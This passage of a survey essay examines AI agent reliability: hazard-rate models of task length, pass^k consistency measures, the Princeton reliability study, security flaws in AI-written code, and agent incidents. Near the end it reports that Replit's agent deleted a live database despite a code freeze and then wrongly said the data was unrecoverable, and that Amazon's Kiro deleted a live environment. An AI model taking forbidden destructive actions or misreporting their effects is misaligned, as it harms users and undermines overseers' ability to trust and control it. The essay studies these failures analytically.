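The 50% horizon is therefore a half-life, and it determines all the other horizons. The 80% horizon is 0.32 times as long, and the 99% horizon is about 1/70 as long. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on one-hour tasks should succeed 81% of the time on two-hour tasks.

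This is nearly LeCun's formula, because (1 − e)^n is very close to e^(−en) when e is small. But Ord counts minutes of human work instead of tokens, and his hazard includes only the mistakes that ruin the task. An agent that repairs more of its mistakes has a lower hazard, even if it makes as many as before.

The model fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, although it has one adjustable number for each agent and METR's has two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was 0.25 times the 50% horizon, fairly close to the predicted 0.32 given the noisy data. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many steps that must all succeed, and that the agents of 2025 were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

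The model also predicts how long dependable agents would take to arrive. The 50% horizon is about 70 times as long as the 99% horizon, a gap of about six doublings. With a doubling every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length nearly four years after the 50% horizon, and each additional nine of reliability takes about two more years. At the pace METR reported in November 2026, the first delay is about 22 months and each additional nine takes about a year.

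Ord noticed that the model fit people less well. METR's human testers succeeded on about half of tasks that took an hour and a half. If their hazard were constant, they would have succeeded on about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, which are eight times as long (0.5^8), but they succeeded on more than 20%. People may be better at correcting their mistakes. Or each tester may have had a constant hazard, but some testers were better than others. The average of their success curves would then fall more slowly than a single constant-hazard curve with the same initial hazard. Ord could not tell which explanation was right, and the same difficulty soon affected the results for AI.

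### Does the risk of failure fall during a task?

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a slightly more flexible curve, the Weibull:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k).

The number s sets the time scale, and the shape k determines how the hazard changes during the task. If k is 1, the hazard is constant, which gives Ord's curve. The hazard rises over time if k is above 1, as it does for ageing machines, and falls if k is below 1. With k at 0.6, for example, it drops by about a quarter each time the elapsed time doubles.

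Hamilton found a k of about 0.6 for most AI models and about 0.37 for people. In February, Ord wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that he had probably been wrong about the constant hazard. He changed his mind because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well. Newer models had about the same k as older ones, and their horizons were longer because the hazard had fallen by the same proportion throughout the task.

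The curves give similar estimates near the 50% horizon but very different ones for tasks that must succeed almost every time. The table shows what each curve implies for an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours.

| Success rate required | Constant hazard | Log-logistic, slope 0.8 | Weibull, shape 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.8 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.7 hours | 1.2 hours |
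| 99% | 23 minutes | 5 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes | 17 seconds | 2 seconds |

On very long tasks the order reverses. For a task of 270 hours, ten times the horizon, a constant hazard gives the agent a 0.1% chance of success, the Weibull curve gives 6% and the log-logistic curve 14%. An agent with a falling hazard is less dependable on short tasks than Ord first thought, but more likely to finish a very long one. If the concern is that an AI might carry out a long harmful plan, and many copies can try, the difference between 0.1% and 14% may matter more than the difference between 23 minutes and five minutes.

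Hamilton found that the log-logistic curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull. Ord slightly preferred the Weibull because he considered it more plausible in advance, but he thought the main lesson was that nobody knew the 99% horizons. In some of Hamilton's fits, the Weibull's 99% horizon was one-twentieth as long as the log-logistic's.

METR does not report 99% horizons, partly because measuring them would require data from a great many short tasks and a few broken tasks would distort them. If one short task in 100 has a faulty scoring program, no agent can score above 99%.

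### What repeated attempts can show

Hamilton's result could also arise because tasks differ in difficulty, an explanation Ord had already raised for people. Suppose half the tasks in a test are easy, with a constant hazard of 0.1 per hour, and half are hard, with a constant hazard of 1 per hour. An agent will succeed on 64% of the one-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant hazard, that would imply success on 40% of the two-hour tasks, but the agent succeeds on 48% because it still completes most of the easy ones. The averages alone would suggest that the hazard falls during a task, even though it is constant in every task.

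Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that this problem is general. If an agent's success follows a log-logistic curve with slope β, a Weibull hazard with any shape k of at least β could have produced exactly that curve, given a suitable spread of difficulty between tasks. For example, a slope of 0.8 is equally compatible with a hazard that falls during each task (k = 0.8), stays constant (k = 1) or rises steeply (k = 2). Collecting more tasks of the same kind would make the curve more precise but would not distinguish between these hazards.

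Zhao also showed how repeated attempts at the same task could help. In his model, an agent completes a task of length t and difficulty Z with probability exp(−Z(t/s)^k). The probability that two independent attempts both succeed is the square of that, exp(−2Z(t/s)^k), which is also the probability of succeeding once on an equally difficult task 2^(1/k) times as long.

If the hazard is constant, doing a task twice in a row is as hard as doing a task of twice the length once. An agent with a 50% horizon of four hours should succeed twice in a row half the time on two-hour tasks if its hazard is constant, on one-hour tasks if the hazard falls during the task (k = 0.5), and on 2.8-hour tasks if the hazard rises (k = 2).

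METR's agents were rather consistent from one attempt to the next. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that an agent's attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected under their model if attempts were independent. When Zhao estimated k for each AI model, no 95% confidence interval clearly indicated a falling hazard. For the five leading AI models in METR's older dataset, the intervals indicated a rising hazard.

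The results from the newer dataset were less stable. In the main analysis, nine of the ten leading models seemed to have a rising hazard. When Zhao used only tasks that people had timed, none clearly did.

These results depend on assumptions that Zhao could not check with METR's data. Attempts at a task must be independent once its difficulty is accounted for, which would be false if, for example, a server problem spoiled several attempts at once. The spread of difficulty must be the same for short and long tasks. A long task must also behave like a short one that goes on for longer. If it does not, a k above 1 may mean only that tasks get harder for AI faster than they get longer for people.

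Zhao's proof removes the main reason Ord gave for changing his mind, but it does not show that the hazard is constant. The figures in the table above remain as uncertain as before, because they depend only on the shape of the overall curve. Researchers have to vary the length of a single task to learn whether agents become more or less likely to fail as they work through it.

### Experiments that lengthen the task

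Akshit Sinha and colleagues tested models on a simple task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, presented in 2026. They gave each model a list of words with a number for each. On every turn, the model received a few of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and the researchers could make it as long as they liked.

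Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn. This is what we would expect if errors compound. An agent that gets 99% of steps right has a half-life of 69 steps, and one that gets 99.5% right has a half-life of 138. An improvement that looks trivial on a single-step test can therefore double the length of task an agent can finish.

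But accuracy on each turn also fell as the run went on, contrary to the assumption of independent errors. To find out why, the researchers varied the number of wrong answers in the record of a model's earlier turns. Models made more mistakes when the record contained more wrong answers. Because one error makes the next more likely in such models, the chance of error per turn rises, and these models do worse on long tasks than LeCun's formula predicts.

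Making the models larger did not fix this problem. Models that reason before answering largely avoided it, and GPT-5 completed more than 1,000 steps in a single turn. The effect that would have strengthened LeCun's argument was therefore real but specific to one way of using language models. Errors in this task are also unusually hard to detect, because nothing marks a total as wrong, whereas a faulty program often crashes.

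Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, used more realistic work. They wrote 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing. They divided these equally between four lengths, from under five minutes to over two hours of human time. Ten models with publicly available weights made more than 23,000 attempts. On average, they completed 76% of the shortest tasks and 52% of the longest.

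Task length mattered much more in programming than in document processing. With partial credit for unfinished work, the average score in programming fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight actions from an agent, because the person spends most of the time reading. A programming task of the same length needs 15 to 25. Every measure based on human time, including METR's, has this weakness, since an agent's opportunities for error depend on what the agent has to do.

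Khanal and colleagues concluded that success rates fall faster as tasks get longer than they would if errors were independent. For example, Qwen3 30B completed 76% of short tasks. If long tasks have four times as many steps, it should complete 0.76^4, or about 33%, of them, but it completed 22%. However, DeepSeek V3, one of the strongest models, did better than the same calculation predicts. It completed 93% of short tasks and 85% of long ones, compared with a predicted 74%. Weaker models seem to recover from their mistakes less often than stronger ones do.

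Accumulated errors may not explain all of the decline. One model, GLM-4.5 Air, stopped before finishing the first part of the task in 1% of attempts at the shortest tasks and 25% at the longest. The researchers took this as a sign that agents persist in early errors, but it could also mean that the long tasks were harder from the start. Letting agents keep notes, which should reduce forgetting, did not improve any model's score on long tasks.

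### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

Researchers write test tasks that are clear and easy to score. The work people give to AI is messier, and in 2026 two companies began publishing how often AI succeeds at it.

In September, OpenAI released its first figures in *Research acceleration* (2026). The company used an AI system to estimate how long each task from its researchers would have taken a person and to judge whether the agent had succeeded, leaving out unclear cases. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, a researcher had stepped in at least once. If people repair the agent's mistakes, the success rate is weaker evidence of what the agent could do alone.

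OpenAI's November update of *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, the rates varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when they monitored training runs but 25% when they wrote software for running finished models.

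These horizons are much shorter than METR's. After allowing for ambiguous requests and broken tools, the technology writer Ramez Naam calculated in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents at OpenAI reached 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes. At Google, which published a similar chart with its Gemini Argon model, the figure was about nine minutes. He estimated from general benchmark scores that METR's method would give 80% horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

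OpenAI's own figures roughly support Naam's observation that the 80% horizon there grew far more slowly than forecasters had expected. A log-logistic curve through the two success rates for October, with each range of task lengths represented by its geometric midpoint, gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The same calculation for March gives 51 minutes and 13 minutes. The 80% figures are rough because they extrapolate a long way from tasks of several hours. The results suggest that agents became much better at long tasks from March to October but hardly more dependable on short ones.

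Part of the gap arises because the people METR timed were skilled but new to each project. When Kwa and colleagues tried a few real problems from METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. At that ratio, a task that takes a newcomer 27 hours would take an insider between 1.5 and 5.4 hours. That range includes the 2.2 hours estimated for OpenAI, so the two sets of data may not conflict at the 50% level.

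At 80%, the same correction leaves a gap of about two to eight times. Messier work could explain this gap. Real requests probably vary more in difficulty than tasks designed for a test, and a wider spread of difficulty flattens the curve, so the 80% horizon falls further below the 50% one. Kwa and colleagues also found that agents did worse on the messier of the study's test tasks, although they improved on these at about the same rate as on the others.

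The slow growth at OpenAI is harder to interpret, because researchers choose what to delegate. OpenAI reported that its staff gave agents longer and higher-level work over the year. If staff delegate harder tasks whenever the agents improve, the success rate can stay flat. Dijkstra thought something similar had happened to programmers. The main advantage of a benchmark is that its fixed set of tasks avoids this problem.

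Naam is right that forecasters should not treat METR's time horizons as the length of job that an employee can hand to an AI without checking its work. The warning also applies to METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, which relied partly on benchmark scores.

### Whether 50% is a useful standard

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of claims about language models, has objected to METR's best-known chart because it counts a task as within a model's reach if the model gets it right half the time, a success rate he says would be unacceptable in most jobs.

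METR chose a 50% success rate because it is the easiest to measure, but it also publishes 80% horizons. The two have grown at similar rates over the long run, so METR expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. If so, requiring higher reliability delays AI's ability to do a given task but does not prevent it. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, an 80% horizon that is one-fifth as long as the 50% horizon is about eight months behind it. A 99% horizon would be about 22 months behind the 50% horizon if the hazard is constant, 30 months with the log-logistic curve in the table and three years with the Weibull.

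How much the required success rate matters also depends on how long it takes to check the work. Suppose a task takes a person 27 hours and an agent completes it half the time. If the agent always tries first, the person spends time checking its work, plus 27 hours doing the task in the half of cases when it fails. If checking takes one hour, the average is 14.5 hours, but if checking takes more than 13.5 hours, using the agent takes more time than it saves. A program that comes with thorough tests is quick to check, while a legal opinion may take nearly long enough to cancel the benefit.

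When results are easy to check, people can also let the agent try again. METR's figures for GPT-5 show why this helps less than it would if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. If that chance were 50%, at least one of seven attempts would succeed 99% of the time. Suppose instead that an agent always succeeds on a third of the tasks, never succeeds on another third, and has a 50% chance on each attempt at the rest. Its average success rate is 50%, but seven attempts raise it only to about 66%, because retrying doesn't help with the tasks it can't do.

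## Whether reliability improves as fast as capability, 2024 to 2026

Retrying a task helps only if somebody can tell which attempt succeeded. An agent that issues refunds or changes flight bookings usually gets one attempt per customer. The company using it therefore needs to know how consistently it handles the same request correctly, which an average success rate does not measure.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

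*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to measure reliability using simulated customer service desks for an online shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow the company's rules while it looks up and changes records. The agent passes if the database ends up in the right state and its replies contain the information the customer needed.

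Researchers were already using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Yao and colleagues added pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If every attempt at every task has the same independent chance p of success, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

With a 70% chance per run and five runs, pass@5 is 99.8% and pass^5 is 17%.

An agent that always succeeds on 70% of tasks and always fails on the rest has the same average success rate, but its pass@5 and pass^5 are both 70%. The gap between the two measures therefore depends on how much an agent's results vary between runs.

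Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k for each task from n runs, c of which succeed. Their estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes, C(c, k)/C(n, k). If an agent succeeds in eight of ten runs, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain only successes, so its pass^5 is about 22%. They then average the estimates over all tasks.

GPT-4o, one of the best models of the time, completed about 61% of the shop's tasks on a single run, but its chance of completing the same task in all eight of eight runs (pass^8) was only about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so the model must have completed some tasks reliably and others only sometimes or never.

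*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out that a single average can still hide changes on individual tasks. If an update makes an agent more reliable at cancelling orders but less reliable at exchanging them, its average pass^k may stay the same even though customers who want an exchange get worse service.

### How the Princeton study measured reliability

Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, made the most detailed attempt to test whether reliability keeps up with capability. They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and devised twelve measures across them, each scored from 0 to 1.

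Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. The researchers measure the consistency of outcomes by averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. They also compare the agent's actions, and the time and money it used, across runs.

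Robustness is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 60% to 54% when people reword its instructions scores 0.9.

Predictability is whether the agent's confidence is a good guide to its success. The main measure is

1 − average of (c − y)²,

where c is the agent's stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that is 90% confident loses 0.01 when it succeeds and 0.81 when it fails. Two other measures separate the skills this combines. Calibration asks whether tasks with 80% confidence succeed 80% of the time. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5.

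The study defines safety narrowly, as 1 minus the product of the probability that the agent breaks a rule and the average severity of a violation. It leaves safety out of the overall reliability score, which is the average of the other three dimensions, because an average could hide a rare but disastrous failure.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on GAIA and the airline part of τ-bench. GAIA's 165 questions require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers used GPT-4o to reword each instruction five times, sometimes with typing mistakes, and a program to inject faults into 20% of tool calls. In other runs they renamed data fields and changed date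 formats. They asked each agent afterwards how confident it was, and used a language model to check for broken rules.

### What improved in two years

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80% across agents, while overall reliability ranges from 0.69 to 0.87.

Part of this contrast comes from how the score works. Every agent scored at least 0.84 for robustness, and even the one with 17% accuracy scored 0.92. Robustness makes up a third of the overall score, so that third had little room to rise, however much the models improved.

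A comparison of two OpenAI models on τ-bench shows the uneven progress more clearly. The figures come from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Measure | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Calibration | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.72 |
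| Robustness to rewording | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Share of tasks with no rule broken | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |

The share of failed runs fell by almost half in four months. The gap between overall reliability and a perfect score shrank by about 40%, but the gap for outcome consistency shrank by only a sixth. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable overall than the models they replaced.

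Low consistency was one of the study's main findings. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order, and the amount of computation they used varied widely. Outcome consistency on the tracker ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. An agent would score about 0.87 if all five runs agreed on four-fifths of the tasks and one run differed from the other four on each remaining task. An early version of the study reported much lower figures because a mistake in the formula gave zero to any task without a unanimous result. Readers found the mistake, and the researchers corrected it.

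Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. Those models' confidence scores matched their overall success rate more closely but didn't indicate which answers were wrong, so the scores would be little help to a person deciding which answers to check.

The newest models also broke fewer rules than older ones. Most violations were minor, and the most common was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

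Agents coped well with injected faults but less well with rewordings, particularly on GAIA. The result for faults may be too favourable, because in the study's published pseudocode the test program itself retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so an agent would receive an error on only about 2% of its calls.

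*Claw-Eval* (2026) used a harsher test, in which up to 60% of calls returned an error or a delay. These disruptions left agents about as likely to succeed at least once in three attempts, but much less likely to succeed all three times. Even for Claude Opus 4.6, the most resilient of the three models in the main test, the gap between these two success rates grew from about 10 percentage points to about 20.

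Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover few of the tasks agents do, and that they tried only one way of connecting the models to tools for each benchmark. A language model judged safety and may have made mistakes. The researchers also set models to choose their most probable output wherever that setting was available, which may make the models look more consistent than they are in ordinary use.

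### Whether enough capability makes reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues argue in an appendix that improving accuracy will not necessarily make agents reliable. They accept that a perfectly accurate agent is also perfectly consistent, but current models are far from 100% accuracy on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder tests as models improve. Below 100%, two agents with the same accuracy can behave very differently. If an agent always fails on the same identifiable tasks, its owner can give those to a person, but if it fails on different tasks each time, the owner has to check everything.

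Pass^k measures how often an agent succeeds on all k runs of a task. If runs are independent and the agent's average success rate is p, pass^k must lie between p^k, when every task is equally hard, and p, when the agent always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the rest. At 80% accuracy, pass^5 can be anywhere from 33% to 80%, so accuracy is a poor guide to consistency. At 99.9% accuracy, the range is only 99.5% to 99.9% for five runs, but it widens to between 37% and 99.9% for 1,000 runs. Greater capability therefore does improve reliability, but a company that runs an agent thousands of times a day needs far more capability than a person who uses one occasionally.

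Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, a summary of the study, estimated that reliability would remain a separate issue from accuracy until autonomous agents in high-stakes work were 99.9% to 99.999% accurate. They did not think agents based on language models were on track for that. They noted that reliability could improve slowly relative to accuracy without improving slowly in absolute terms, and that if the trend continued in a straight line, agents would be perfectly reliable in three years. They doubted that the trend would stay straight, because they expected each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the one before, much as Karpathy had found with driverless cars.

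### Random and systematic errors

An agent that gives a different wrong answer each time has a different problem from one that always gives the same wrong answer. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of each there is. They used a standard decomposition from statistics,

error = bias² + variance,

where bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from that average. They call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

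Researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, usually collecting at least 30 answers to each. When a model reasoned longer or took more actions, a larger share of its error was random. For example, Sonnet 4 gave a different answer almost every time they asked it about being disconnected.

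Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. Both groups were about equally accurate, but a larger share of the error in the long attempts was random. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests a different reason, which is that a long argument can make more of the possible answers seem plausible, whatever model produces it. That would undermine a conclusion about how the models work, but people who give agents long tasks would still see more varied mistakes.

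The results for model size were mixed. As Qwen3 models got larger, the random share of their errors fell on easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, meaning that they learned which point to move towards sooner than they learned to reach it consistently.

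Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks were more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The online commentator RobertM objected in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026) that the share of error due to variance is a poor measure of coherence in the ordinary sense. By that measure, a model with tiny variance and even tinier bias would count as very incoherent, although it would almost never make a mistake.

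A simple case supports this objection. Suppose a model's code fails a particular test with probability q. If success scores 1 and failure scores 0, the squared bias is q² and the variance is q(1 − q), so the total error is q. The variance's share of that error, the random share, is 1 − q. This share is zero for a model that fails every time and 99% for one that fails once in 100 attempts, so on a single such test, a model becomes more "incoherent" just by improving. The same effect can't easily explain the results for long tasks, because models tend to fail more often on those, which by itself would lower the random share.

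RobertM also argued that coherence stayed the same or increased with size in most of the experiments. A reply on behalf of the paper accepted some of the criticism, including that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for superintelligence. The researchers' later blog post calls the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent and says their most robust finding is the effect of longer reasoning. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

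The distinction between random and systematic errors is still useful for making agents more reliable, because averaging removes only the random ones. When Hägele and colleagues averaged groups of up to 32 answers from one model, the variance fell in proportion to the size of the group and the bias stayed the same. Averaging works for exam questions, but an agent can't average an action it has already taken, such as sending a refund.

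### Why training may raise capability faster

One possible reason is that developers train and compare models on average scores. Raising an agent's success rate on one task from 0 to 20% increases the average over all tasks as much as raising it from 80% to 100%. But the first change raises pass^5 on that task from 0 to only 0.03%, while the second raises it from 33% to 100%. A developer who looks only at the average has no reason to prefer the second change.

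Rewarding a high average score is compatible with consistency, because a model can only get the best possible average by succeeding every time. Yue and colleagues (2025) compared language models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but with enough attempts the original models solved more problems. In these experiments, training mainly made the models more dependable at things they could already do sometimes. The focus on average scores may therefore explain developers' choice of tasks better than it explains why models are inconsistent on the tasks they are trained for. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that calibration and safety improved most because developers deliberately worked on them, but companies do not publish enough about their training to confirm this.

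Rare situations are also scarce in training data, and failing at them hardly lowers an agent's average score. If an unusual refund rule matters in one conversation out of 10,000, an agent that always gets it wrong loses only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes fits this explanation. So does the finding that reliability improved more on τ-bench, which has a fixed set of tools and rules, than on GAIA, where agents work with whatever is on the web, although the two benchmarks differ in other ways. But scarce data can't fully explain inconsistency, because the Princeton agents got different results on the same task under the same conditions. At most, scarce data might leave a model's options so closely matched that a tiny difference in computation changes which one it picks.

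Larger models may also attempt a task in more ways, some of which fail. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this explains why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Khanal and colleagues similarly found that the four models whose results became most variable as tasks got longer were also the four most successful on the longest tasks.

A less interesting explanation for both findings is that a model that nearly always fails is consistent. The top three agents in the ranking on Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA* answered only 20% to 35% of the questions correctly. To test whether extra options cause inconsistency, researchers would have to compare large and small models on tasks where they succeed equally often.

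Finally, some tests reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", even a guess with a 10% chance of being right raises the expected score. If a wrong answer instead loses three points, guessing helps only when the answer is more than 75% likely to be right. In *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI argued that the usual scoring trains models to guess rather than admit uncertainty. It compared two of its models on a set of factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, answered almost everything, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. A small version of GPT-5 declined to answer about half the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. On accuracy alone, o4-mini would rank slightly higher, although it made almost three times as many errors.

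This is good evidence that scoring affects how often models give wrong answers, and that developers can reduce these errors. It is less informative about agents that carry out tasks, which usually fail by taking a wrong action rather than by guessing a fact wrong. Abstaining at the right moments also requires a model to tell its likely successes from its likely failures, an ability that did not improve on GAIA.

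### Newer models and harder tasks

Some models released since the Princeton study are much more consistent. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested agents on 507 business tasks, 20 times each. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 46% of attempts and had an average 12% chance of succeeding on all 20 attempts at a task. For the later GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 58% and 47%, so reliability on these tasks improved faster than average performance. Claude Opus 5 did slightly better on the 20-attempt measure, at 48%.

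Some capable models were still unreliable. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, solved 94% of the tasks at least once, more than any other model tested, but had only an 18% chance of succeeding all 20 times.

Models with similar average scores can also differ in consistency. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave agents five attempts at each of a set of programming tasks in unfamiliar code. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks on 27% of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra on 23%. Opus earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, compared with Astra's 36, but Astra earned them on all five attempts for 15 tasks, compared with Opus's nine. A programmer with good tests might prefer Opus, while one who has to rely on a single attempt might prefer Astra. Claude Fable 5.1 had the most stable average from one run of the benchmark to the next, yet its scores on individual tasks varied most. These variations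 cancelled out, so a company could not have detected them by comparing total scores across repeated runs.

These results count against the idea that capable models must be inconsistent. But a model that is consistent on one set of tasks may still be inconsistent on harder ones. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol four times on each of 618 tasks in an easier and a harder setting. The gap between the share of tasks it solved at least once and the share it solved every time was 9 percentage points in the easier setting and 27 in the harder one. People who give better agents harder work, as OpenAI's researchers did, may therefore notice little improvement in consistency.

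## AI that writes, attacks and verifies software, 2024 to 2026

AI agents write a growing share of the world's software. Their work partly tests whether software is unwieldy because of human error or by its nature, a question Lanier raised. If human error is the cause, agents that write, attack and check code should eventually produce programs with far fewer faults.

### Faults in AI-written code

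To compare AI and human programmers fairly, researchers need code that both have written for similar purposes. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) notes that most security tests of AI-written code include no matching human code.

*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compares more than 500,000 samples of Python and Java code written by human developers and three language models (ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen-Coder). The AI-written code was simpler and more repetitive, but it had more unused code, leftover debugging code and high-risk security vulnerabilities. The human code was more complex and had more maintenance problems. The three models are well behind those of late 2026, and the study's defect counts, like older defect densities, can't be converted into failures per hour.

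Studies without a human comparison give widely different figures for weaknesses in AI-generated code. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites an analysis by Schreiber and Tippe of 7,703 public files that programmers had credited to AI tools, in which 12.1% contained at least one recognised type of weakness. It also cites a figure of 45% from Jens Wessling of Veracode, which sells security testing. Veracode had chosen tasks prone to well-known security mistakes, which probably explains much of the difference.

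Working code can also be insecure. In BaxBench, a 2025 benchmark, Vero and colleagues asked models to write the server side of small web applications, and then attacked the programs. The best model, OpenAI's o1, produced working code on 62% of the tasks. On average, the researchers could break into about half of each model's working programs.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, another 2025 study, gave agents 200 requests for new features in real projects. With Claude 4 Sonnet, 61% of the solutions worked but only 10.5% were secure. The researchers had deliberately picked requests that human programmers had originally fulfilled with insecure code. Those programmers would have scored zero by the same standard, so the result doesn't show that agents write less secure code than people do.

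Two small trials published in 2023 gave an AI assistant to some programmers and not to others, which is the most direct way to measure the effect of AI. Perry and colleagues found that people with an assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. Sandoval and colleagues found that students with an assistant introduced critical security bugs at most 10% more often than those without. Both trials used assistants older than ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to the agents of 2026.

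The amount of code AI writes may matter as much as its quality. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in 2026 as a few years earlier. If the number of faults per line had stayed the same, they would also have been adding eight times as many faults per day. To keep that number constant, faults per line would have to fall by seven-eighths, and none of these studies found that large an improvement over human code.

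### The Replit deletion and an outage at Amazon

An agent with access to a running system can do damage immediately, before anyone uses its code. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building a business application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent should change nothing without his permission. On the ninth day of the project, the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It then reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin tried anyway and succeeded.

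The agent broke an instruction, but the system's design made this far more serious, because the freeze existed only as text in a conversation and the agent's account still had permission to delete the live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones and worked on a mode that would let the agent plan without changing anything.

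Separating the databases would have contained the damage even if the agent had been no more reliable. An agent that ignores a freeze on one task in 1,000 would do so about once every five weeks if a company gave it 200 tasks a week. Each mistake would waste a little time if the agent could reach only a practice copy, but could stop the business if it could reach the live database.

A similar failure interrupted a service at Amazon for 13 hours in December 2025. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, the company's own coding agent, change a live system, and that the agent had deleted and recreated the whole environment. Amazon replied that the interruption had affected only a tool for tracking spending, in one of its two regions in mainland China, and that the cause was human error. Kiro normally asks for authorisation before it acts, but the engineer had broader permissions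 than expected. Amazon said any developer tool could have caused the same problem.

Amazon was right that tighter permissions would have prevented the outage. But people give agents broad permissions to avoid having to approve every step, and those permissions are riskier when an agent may choose to delete a whole environment. Amazon later required a second person to review access to live systems, which would probably have stopped the deletion but also reduces the speed that makes agents attractive. Neither case shows how often agents fail, because nobody has published how many times agents changed live systems without trouble.

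### Finding bugs

AI has quickly improved at finding bugs that people left in software. Anthropic tested its models on 21 known bugs from four widely used programs, giving the models the faulty code without the later fix. All were logic bugs, in which a program breaks a rule it should follow. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), a bug counted as found only if the model supplied an input on which the faulty and repaired versions behaved differently.

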